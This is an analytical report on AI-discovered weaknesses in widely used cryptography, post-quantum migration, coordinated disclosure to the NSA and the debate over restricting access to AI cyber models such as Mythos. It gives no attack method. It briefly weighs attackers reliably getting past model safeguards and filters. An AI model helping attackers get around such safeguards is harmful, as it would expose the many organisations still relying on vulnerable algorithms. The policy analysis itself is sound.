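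Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attack. An attacker who can carry out a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to break an algorithm with 128 bits of strength, a common standard. A weakness that reduced the strength to 100 bits would make the attack 268 million times faster, but the attack would still take 40,000 years. At 80 bits, it would take two weeks. A cryptographer might call the algorithm "broken" in both cases, and nothing the companies or governments have published shows which case is closer to the weaknesses they disclosed.

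### The official warnings

The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which include classified ones, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms that run on ordinary computers but should also withstand a future quantum computer. In the same warning, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA said adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

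Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery a day later. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the finding was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the finding. The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not explain how the NCSC had checked the finding, so his confirmation may not be fully independent.

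The companies also say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards institute. But they are bringing forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. Britain still wants its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030. The companies know exactly what they found, so their timetable is probably a better guide to its seriousness than their reassurance. But they are also attractive targets and have many skilled engineers, so they might be rushing to address a weakness that most organisations could safely deal with later.

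### What the move to new standards involves

An organisation first has to find out where it uses the old algorithms. At Harrow, those places would include the website, staff logins, backups, and handheld warehouse scanners. It then replaces the method for agreeing on secret keys, because an eavesdropper can record today's traffic and decrypt it years later. Many systems can already use a hybrid method, which combines an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to break both.

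Signatures take longer to replace. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, points out that they are secure only once a system no longer trusts any vulnerable key. If Harrow's computers accept both old and new signatures, an attacker can forge an old one. For systems that cannot use the new signatures yet, the NSA suggests stronger versions of the old algorithms as a stopgap. Harrow may have to throw away scanners it cannot update.

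Much of the move to post-quantum encryption will happen without users noticing. Whitehouse said it already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people with automatic updates would get the improvement without doing anything. Older government and industrial systems will be harder to upgrade. An executive order from June gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. After the disclosures, NIST said it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms.

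In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the urgency because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. If AI later finds a weakness in one of them, organisations will have to migrate again. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* therefore treats the ability to replace algorithms as part of the migration.

### HAWK and the difference that deployment makes

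In July Anthropic had openly published an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for post-quantum signatures. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to develop the attack. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the attack effectively halved its key strength. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

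Publishing the attack put nobody at risk, because no production system used HAWK. It also let outsiders check the result. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that such an attack is extremely easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys.

The designers of a widely used algorithm cannot protect its users by withdrawing it, because thousands of companies have built it into browsers, phones, payment terminals and cars, and each company has to replace it separately. Until a company does, anyone who understands a published attack and can afford the computing can use the attack against that company's products.

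Anthropic sometimes publishes attacks on mathematics that people rely on. On 30 November it released research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, after sharing it with outside cryptographers and the US government. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) says this attack would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems. Publishing it therefore gave attackers nothing they could use. Anthropic withheld the other weakness, which suggests, but does not prove, that it considers that one closer to practical use.

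### Restricting a finding instead of a model

A developer can end access to a model by closing an account, but a finding is harder to take back. A mathematical attack may fit on a few pages, so an employee could memorise the main idea and explain it to a new employer, who would not need the model to use it. Neither the developer nor the former employer could monitor how the attack was then used.

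However, far fewer people need the finding. Harrow's security team has to use a capable model itself to search its own software for flaws, but to replace weak cryptography it only needs to know which algorithms to remove and what to install instead. The companies can therefore keep the method secret without much harm to defenders, as long as the advice about what to replace is clear.

Secrecy also fails if customers can ask a released model to find the weakness again. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are strengthening safeguards to keep both commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's research chief had gone further and told staff to stop using AI on mathematical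 problems that might break cryptography. The reported instruction is in tension with the joint statement, in which the companies defend such testing as best practice and cite Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries.

Safeguards of this kind can hinder honest cryptographers. In a passage from July that Willison (2026) reproduces, Green argues that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing its new algorithms now. A rule against attacking widely used cryptography would still allow testing of candidates like HAWK. But it could block outside tests of the new lattice-based standards, which everyone is being told to adopt and which are becoming widely used.

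### How long a third discoverer would need

The companies do not say whether they found the same weakness. If they did, the discovery probably depends more on having a strong enough model than on one researcher's unusual idea. If they found different ones, the old cryptography has more than one weakness. In both cases, a third developer with a comparable model would have a good chance of finding one.

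Open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind closed ones in most tests this year. If they improve at codebreaking mathematics at the same pace, they might match the unreleased models between the spring and autumn of 2027. That range allows extra time because the unreleased models were ahead of anything on sale. It is a rough guess, since none of the tests measured codebreaking mathematics and the companies have withheld the discovery dates, but it is consistent with the companies' deadline of mid-2027. A foreign intelligence service could find the weaknesses sooner with a private model or its own mathematicians, and would have no reason to announce it.

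Knowing that a weakness exists makes searching for it more attractive. Suppose a search costs $10 million, success would be worth $100 million, and a team has an even chance of finding the weakness if there is one. If the team thinks there is only a 5% chance that a weakness exists, the search is worth $2.5 million on average, so the team doesn't attempt it. If an official warning raises that chance to 80%, the search is worth $40 million. These numbers are invented, but they show how a warning can help an attacker even if it contains no mathematics.

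The NSA's guidance may also have revealed where the weakness was. Within hours, Valsorda noticed that the NSA had told operators to check for 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256, but not for RSA. He concluded that these curves were probably much weaker than people had thought, and that the attack ran on ordinary computers. Schneier then heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was "broken". Google's Chrome team also announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the authorities that issue website certificates.

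The evidence is still indirect. Int08h also cites the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who notes that the NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list a decade ago, so its absence now is weak evidence of a new break. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The NSA could hardly have told operators what to replace without giving such hints.

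### The case for telling governments first

A company that finds a weakness in widely used cryptography has no single software maker to report it to. The US government can check the mathematics, set deadlines for its own agencies, warn allies, and convene browser and cloud companies. On 2 December, eight of those companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call to migrate. Publishing the attack first would have informed criminals and foreign governments at the same time as defenders, who need far longer to act. Goldwasser supports coordinated disclosure for this reason, though her company sells encryption products and benefits from demand for stronger cryptography.

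### The case against

The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American secrets, so it could use a weakness while its targets still rely on the old algorithms. Publishing the details would help those targets understand the danger. As a precedent for distrust, Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA put a backdoor in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which made secrets easier for the agency to recover.

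Some critics suspect that the NSA already knew about the weakness. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, speculates that the agency dropped P-256 because of it, but offers no direct evidence. Whitehouse called the discovery new, though Britain might not know everything the NSA knows. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that if the agency kept the weakness secret, it wasted years in which organisations could have migrated calmly. He adds that the government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws probably does not cover attacks on mathematics.

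The public warning is evidence against the view that the NSA only wanted to exploit the weakness, since the agency could have quietly changed the cryptography on American classified systems without alerting every foreign government to do the same. But the companies have not said when they told the NSA, so outsiders cannot tell how long it had the details before it warned anyone else.

Secrecy has also left most defenders dependent on rumours. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. He fears a rushed migration that takes important systems offline. A bank in Brazil, for example, has to rely on blog posts interpreting an American advisory to decide how much to spend and which systems to replace first. The NCSC got a classified briefing, but it is not publicly known which other governments did.

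Telling the US government before the public was reasonable because the repairs will take a long time. Leaving the rest of the process to two companies and an agency with an interest in both outcomes is harder to justify. Anthropic showed its lattice research to independent cryptographers before publication. A similar group could check the secret findings and confirm which algorithms need replacing without revealing the method. The companies could also set a date for publishing the details, as they do for software flaws, but they did not set one in their joint statement.

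## What wide or narrow access means for national security

People who disagree about access to AI cyber capabilities mostly agree that attackers will eventually get equal tools. They disagree about how much defenders can accomplish before then, and about who should choose the defenders.

### Restriction, to hold attackers back

Anthropic has been the main advocate of restricting access, although it has loosened its own limits since April. Its argument holds even if restriction only delays the spread of these capabilities. Just Security accepts that restricting release "only buys time", but warns that Mythos could make high-end hacking possible for many more governments and criminal groups.

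The delay also hurts defenders. Schools, hospitals and utilities outside the access programmes couldn't use the model either, and according to Just Security, many of them may move to services run by a few large companies that can. Restriction matters less for commercial software. A hospital rarely repairs its own software, so if the makers have the model, the hospital only has to install their patches. But nobody with the model will look at a badly configured network or a program written for one hospital.

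### Wide access, to arm defenders

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) argues that giving defenders stronger models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before its makers do. The security experts who wrote to Lutnick in June also wanted defenders to keep the best tools. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* says a researcher has already used Kimi K3, which anyone can download, to discover new vulnerabilities. If attackers can do the same, withholding better models mainly weakens defenders.

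Defenders far outnumber attackers, but this helps less than it seems to because attackers can choose unprotected targets. If 10,000 companies run the same faulty program and 9,900 install the patch, an attacker will look for the other 100. Supporters of wide access can answer that one honest person who finds a flaw in shared software can protect every user who updates. This is a good argument for letting many people search for flaws, but a weaker one for letting them all build exploits, since the best restricted models were still better at building exploits than any model a criminal could download.

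### Public authority, because companies should not decide

Senator Warner told the story about Mythos to argue for mandatory testing. Just Security calls Glasswing a promising start that "leaves too much to individual companies' judgment". It argues that safeguards can work as a strategy only if every dangerous model has them, including Chinese open-source models, and that this would require regulation and negotiation.

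Critics also have reason to distrust the companies' choices because the companies have a commercial interest in them. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and notes that selective access lets developers guard a dangerous product while making money from it.

But the government has its own interests, and in June it showed that it can act abruptly. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government's part in releasing GPT-5.6 "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". A statute with published criteria, a civilian regulator and a right of appeal would address much of these concerns. The regulator would also have to work quickly, since Anthropic was selling the public a safeguarded model of the same class nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview.

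### When a head start pays

In a simple model, the benefit of delaying attackers' access depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws and how long their head start lasts. Suppose widely used software contains 1,000 serious flaws that a new AI model can find. Defenders get the AI model first and repair a fixed share *r* of the remaining flaws each month, where a flaw counts as repaired once users have installed the patch. Attackers get an equally capable AI model after *T* months, when 1,000 × (1 − *r*)^*T* flaws are still open. All the numbers here are assumptions.

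| Share repaired each month | Open after 3 months | Open after 6 months | Open after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 857 | 735 | 540 |
| 15% | 614 | 377 | 142 |
| 30% | 343 | 118 | 14 |

Without a head start for defenders, attackers would find all 1,000 flaws open. If defenders repair 30% of the remaining flaws each month, a six-month head start removes almost nine-tenths of them. If they repair 5% a month, it removes about a quarter, and attackers can still use the rest half a year later. Repairing 90% of the flaws takes about 6.5 months at the fastest rate, 14 months at the middle rate and 45 months at the slowest. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber tests in October, so only the fastest rate would repair about 90% of the flaws before attackers who depend on those models caught up.

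Repairing flaws faster helps defenders about as much as having a longer head start. If defenders repair 5% of flaws a month and have a three-month head start, tripling their repair speed leaves 614 flaws open, while tripling the head start leaves 630. A developer cannot make its rivals wait, so it can do more by helping with repairs. By November, open-source maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That pace is slower than even the one in the table's first row, although many of the reports were recent.

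The table assumes that restriction keeps the model from every attacker and doesn't slow repairs. To relax both assumptions, suppose that wide access would raise the repair rate from 5% to 30% because every company could search its own software. Count each month that a flaw stays open to an attacker with the model as one flaw-month of exposure. There are three cases:

- **Immediate wide release.** Attackers have the model from the start, and defenders repair 30% a month. Total exposure is about 3,330 flaw-months.
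- **A six-month restriction that works.** Defenders repair 5% a month until the model becomes widely available, and 30% after that. Exposure is about 2,450 flaw-months, all of it after the restriction ends.
- **A six-month restriction against an attacker who already has an equal model.** Exposure is about 7,750 flaw-months, because the attacker can use the model while most defenders cannot.

With these numbers, restriction is better only if the chance that the attacker already has an equal model is less than one in six. That threshold is the repair rate under restriction (5%) divided by the repair rate under wide access (30%), and it doesn't depend on the length of the head start.

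This helps explain why people can agree on the facts and still disagree about access. Restriction is likely to work against a ransomware gang, which probably has no secret frontier model. It is less likely to work against an intelligence service, which is more likely to have stolen or built one. The threshold also depends on how much faster defenders would repair flaws under wide access. Overloaded volunteer maintainers might repair no faster, so restriction would not slow them down, but a bank with hundreds of security staff might repair much faster.

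Releasing models publicly with safeguards is meant to speed up repairs without ending the head start. If repairs reached the 30% rate and the filters stopped attackers, 118 flaws would remain after six months instead of 735. If attackers could reliably get past the filters, the outcome would be closer to that of an immediate wide release.

The model also leaves out new code. If programmers introduced 20 serious flaws a month and defenders repaired 30% of the open ones each month, about 67 would be open at any time. A head start doesn't help with flaws written after it ends, unless developers use the same tools to check code before they ship it.

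### Attacks during the flood of discoveries

By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of this year's flaws with the help of AI, which *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) also reports.

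VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026, about 1.4% of the total. That is the same share as in the first half of the year, and down from 2.7% in late 2023. VulnCheck compares flaws newly listed as exploited with flaws newly published in the same period, so its figure is probably not comparable with the historical 5 to 6% that Just Security gives.

The share of flaws that are exploited has held steady, but the total is growing fast, so more flaws are being exploited. Garrity counted 495 exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or about 83 a month. If the November figure uses the same method, the pace since June has been nearly 200 a month. Part of that jump may come from differences in counting, since Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, had only 674 for the first eight months.

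Google's count is smaller but also rising. Its researchers found 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. That is a two-thirds increase in the monthly rate.

Zero Day Clock does not calculate the share of published flaws that are exploited, because that share could fall even if attackers exploited as many flaws as before. More organisations can now register vulnerabilities, which raises the number published without affecting attacks.

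Attackers have also become faster. The median time between the publication of a flaw and evidence that attackers had exploited it fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program and work out what a patch repaired. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, responded in June with a directive that sets deadlines for federal agencies to repair flaws. The deadline depends on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. In the worst case, an agency has three days to repair the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in.

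Garrity concludes that the evidence so far doesn't justify the alarm about AI. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, he found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. But his count covers only flaws that researchers found and registered. An intelligence service that finds a zero-day with AI will not register it, and if the service uses it carefully, no catalogue will list it. Access to the strongest models was also restricted for much of the period. The record is good evidence that publishing tens of thousands of extra flaws did not make each one more likely to be exploited, but weak evidence of what attackers would do with unrestricted models. Garrity also cautions that attackers may exploit a flaw months or years after it is published.

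### Agencies that attack and defend

When the NSA finds a flaw in a widely used program, it can protect American systems and everyone else's by telling the program's maker. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign systems, which leaves American users of the program exposed. A stronger AI model makes both options more valuable.

The US government has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and published its charter in November 2017. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets disclosure as the default, "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. The process works roughly as follows:

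1. An agency learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known.
2. It sends a secretariat a description of the flaw, the names of the affected products, and a recommendation on whether to disclose it, according to *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. The NSA runs the secretariat, as Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* notes.
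3. The Equities Review Board, whose members come from numerous agencies, considers whether to tell the maker or temporarily withhold the information, according to Balch & Bingham's *White House Announces Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*.

Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some software flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that the government may need them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". A flaw in software that a hostile intelligence service uses might be the only way to discover what that service is planning.

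AI strains this procedure. If a model found 5,000 new flaws for an agency in a year, the board would need almost 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to spend 20 minutes on each. Withholding a flaw also becomes harder to justify when several developers have models that could find it independently. The board would do better to disclose flaws in common software automatically and debate only the exceptions.

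CISA has no intelligence mission that would give it a reason to leave software flaws unfixed. Yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA did not have Mythos, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model and the NSA was already using it. Axios could not establish why, and noted that the administration had spent the previous year reducing CISA's capacity. The NSA could use the model for both attack and defence before CISA could use it to protect civilian networks.

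### From the NSA's tools to WannaCry

The government published the charter after losing control of some of its own attack tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking top-secret NSA tools in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A month later the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread from machine to machine, and the NotPetya attack did the same in June. The Washington Times (2017) links the charter's release to growing concern about the government's hoarding of exploits.

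Microsoft had issued a patch in March, a month before the leak and two months before WannaCry. The attack spread through machines whose owners had not installed the patch. Secrecy had kept the exploit from criminals until the leak, but it had also left users unaware that they needed a fix.

A leaked AI model would be harder to contain than EternalBlue. Microsoft could stop that exploit with one patch, whereas someone with a model's weights could keep producing new exploits. But a leak is less likely than in 2016. An exploit is a small file that runs on an ordinary computer, while a frontier model's weights are much larger and need expensive processors, so fewer thieves could steal them unnoticed or use them. A government that keeps a model to itself still needs to repair the flaws it finds before the model leaks.

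### Depending on a private supplier

Axios reported that while the White House was negotiating for Mythos in April, even US officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) adds that use of the model was spreading within the Defense Department, though Reuters could not immediately verify this.

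The NSA's loss of access to Mythos 5 in June is the clearest example of the risk. According to a US official cited by Defense One, the agency's red teams had authority to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing. Their ability to test classified systems therefore depended on a private company's access programme, which the government could disrupt by acting against the company.

A government could keep a copy of the model's weights in its own data centre, so that a commercial dispute or a badly drafted order would not cut off its testers. But then the developer could no longer see how the government used the model, and thieves would have another place to steal it from. An open-weight model is a cheaper fallback that nobody can withdraw, but it would perform worse. Contracts with several developers, with an open-weight model in reserve, seem the best first step, because testers who lost one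 company's model in a dispute would still have another close to the frontier.

### What allies have had

Allies depend on both the American companies and the American government. In the spring, according to Just Security, foreign governments had very limited access to Mythos, and European allies were asking why a private US company was making decisions so important to their security.

Britain has had more access for testing, through its AI Security Institute, than for defence. At the end of May, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said British banks had not yet arranged access to Mythos. According to Kutler and Weldon, he argued that a single national approach could not work because a cyberattack in one country can affect others.

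The European Union's cybersecurity agency and NATO reportedly joined Glasswing in June, ten days before the US directive barred foreigners from Mythos 5. Anthropic may now give a French power company the same model as an American one, but the French company has to worry about a foreign government as well as a foreign supplier.

The directive was still in force on 22 June, when the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint warning about frontier AI. The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The agencies' heads expected the models to transform cyber attack and defence within months, and urged organisations to use AI in their own defence. The NSA and CISA signed the warning while another part of the US government was blocking citizens of the other four countries from using two of the strongest models.

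Most of the agencies' recommendations do not require a frontier model. The agencies told leaders to disconnect systems that do not need to be exposed, patch faster, replace unsupported software, tighten control over accounts, and rehearse their response to a break-in. An ally without Mythos can do all of this, and the head-start model suggests faster patching helps about as much as extra time. New Zealand's agency was also assessing frontier models to inform its response, according to interest.co.nz.

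### Classified systems if outsiders can get the tools

Even if any criminal or foreign intelligence service could obtain a model as good as Mythos, the defence ministry in the earlier example would still keep most of them out because its network is separate.

An AI model that can break into secure systems would most help intelligence services that already have a way into a ministry's network, such as a recruited employee. If their work inside the network took hours instead of weeks, the ministry's staff would have much less time to notice it. The ministry would have to install patches within days, restrict what each account can reach, and plan as if an intruder were already inside.

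The ministry's suppliers would be in greater danger than its network. A small contractor that writes software for the ministry probably works on ordinary computers connected to the internet, which outsiders can attack directly. They could steal the source code of a program that nobody outside the ministry had been able to study, or tamper with its next update. The ministry therefore has a strong reason to want good defensive models for its contractors, including small firms that would struggle to pass the checks for the upper tiers of access.

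### Classified systems if only one government can

Now suppose only the US government has the model. It can search its own classified systems first and repair them before anyone else knows about the flaws. If the allied ministry runs the same document-conversion program, its safety depends on whether Washington shares what it finds. Washington might hesitate to share if an adversary's military also uses the program, because a patch would protect the adversary too.

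A monopoly that will last only months limits how long the US government can sensibly delay repairs. If rivals are six months behind and the government needs four months to patch all its classified machines, it can exploit the flaw abroad for about two months before it has to start repairs at home. If it waits longer, some of its own systems will still be vulnerable when rivals catch up. Even two months may be too long if rivals are closer than it thinks.

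A Just Security article predicts that China and Russia will fear that the United States will use frontier models against them. It says this fear will push Chinese companies to catch up by any available means, including distillation, and give China more reason to negotiate over AI security. Adversaries might also replace American software or disconnect more of their networks from the internet, which would make them harder to spy on.

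They would have to make these decisions without knowing what the model could do. A foreign defence ministry that heard Warner's remark about Mythos could not check it, and a cautious ministry would plan as if it were literally true.
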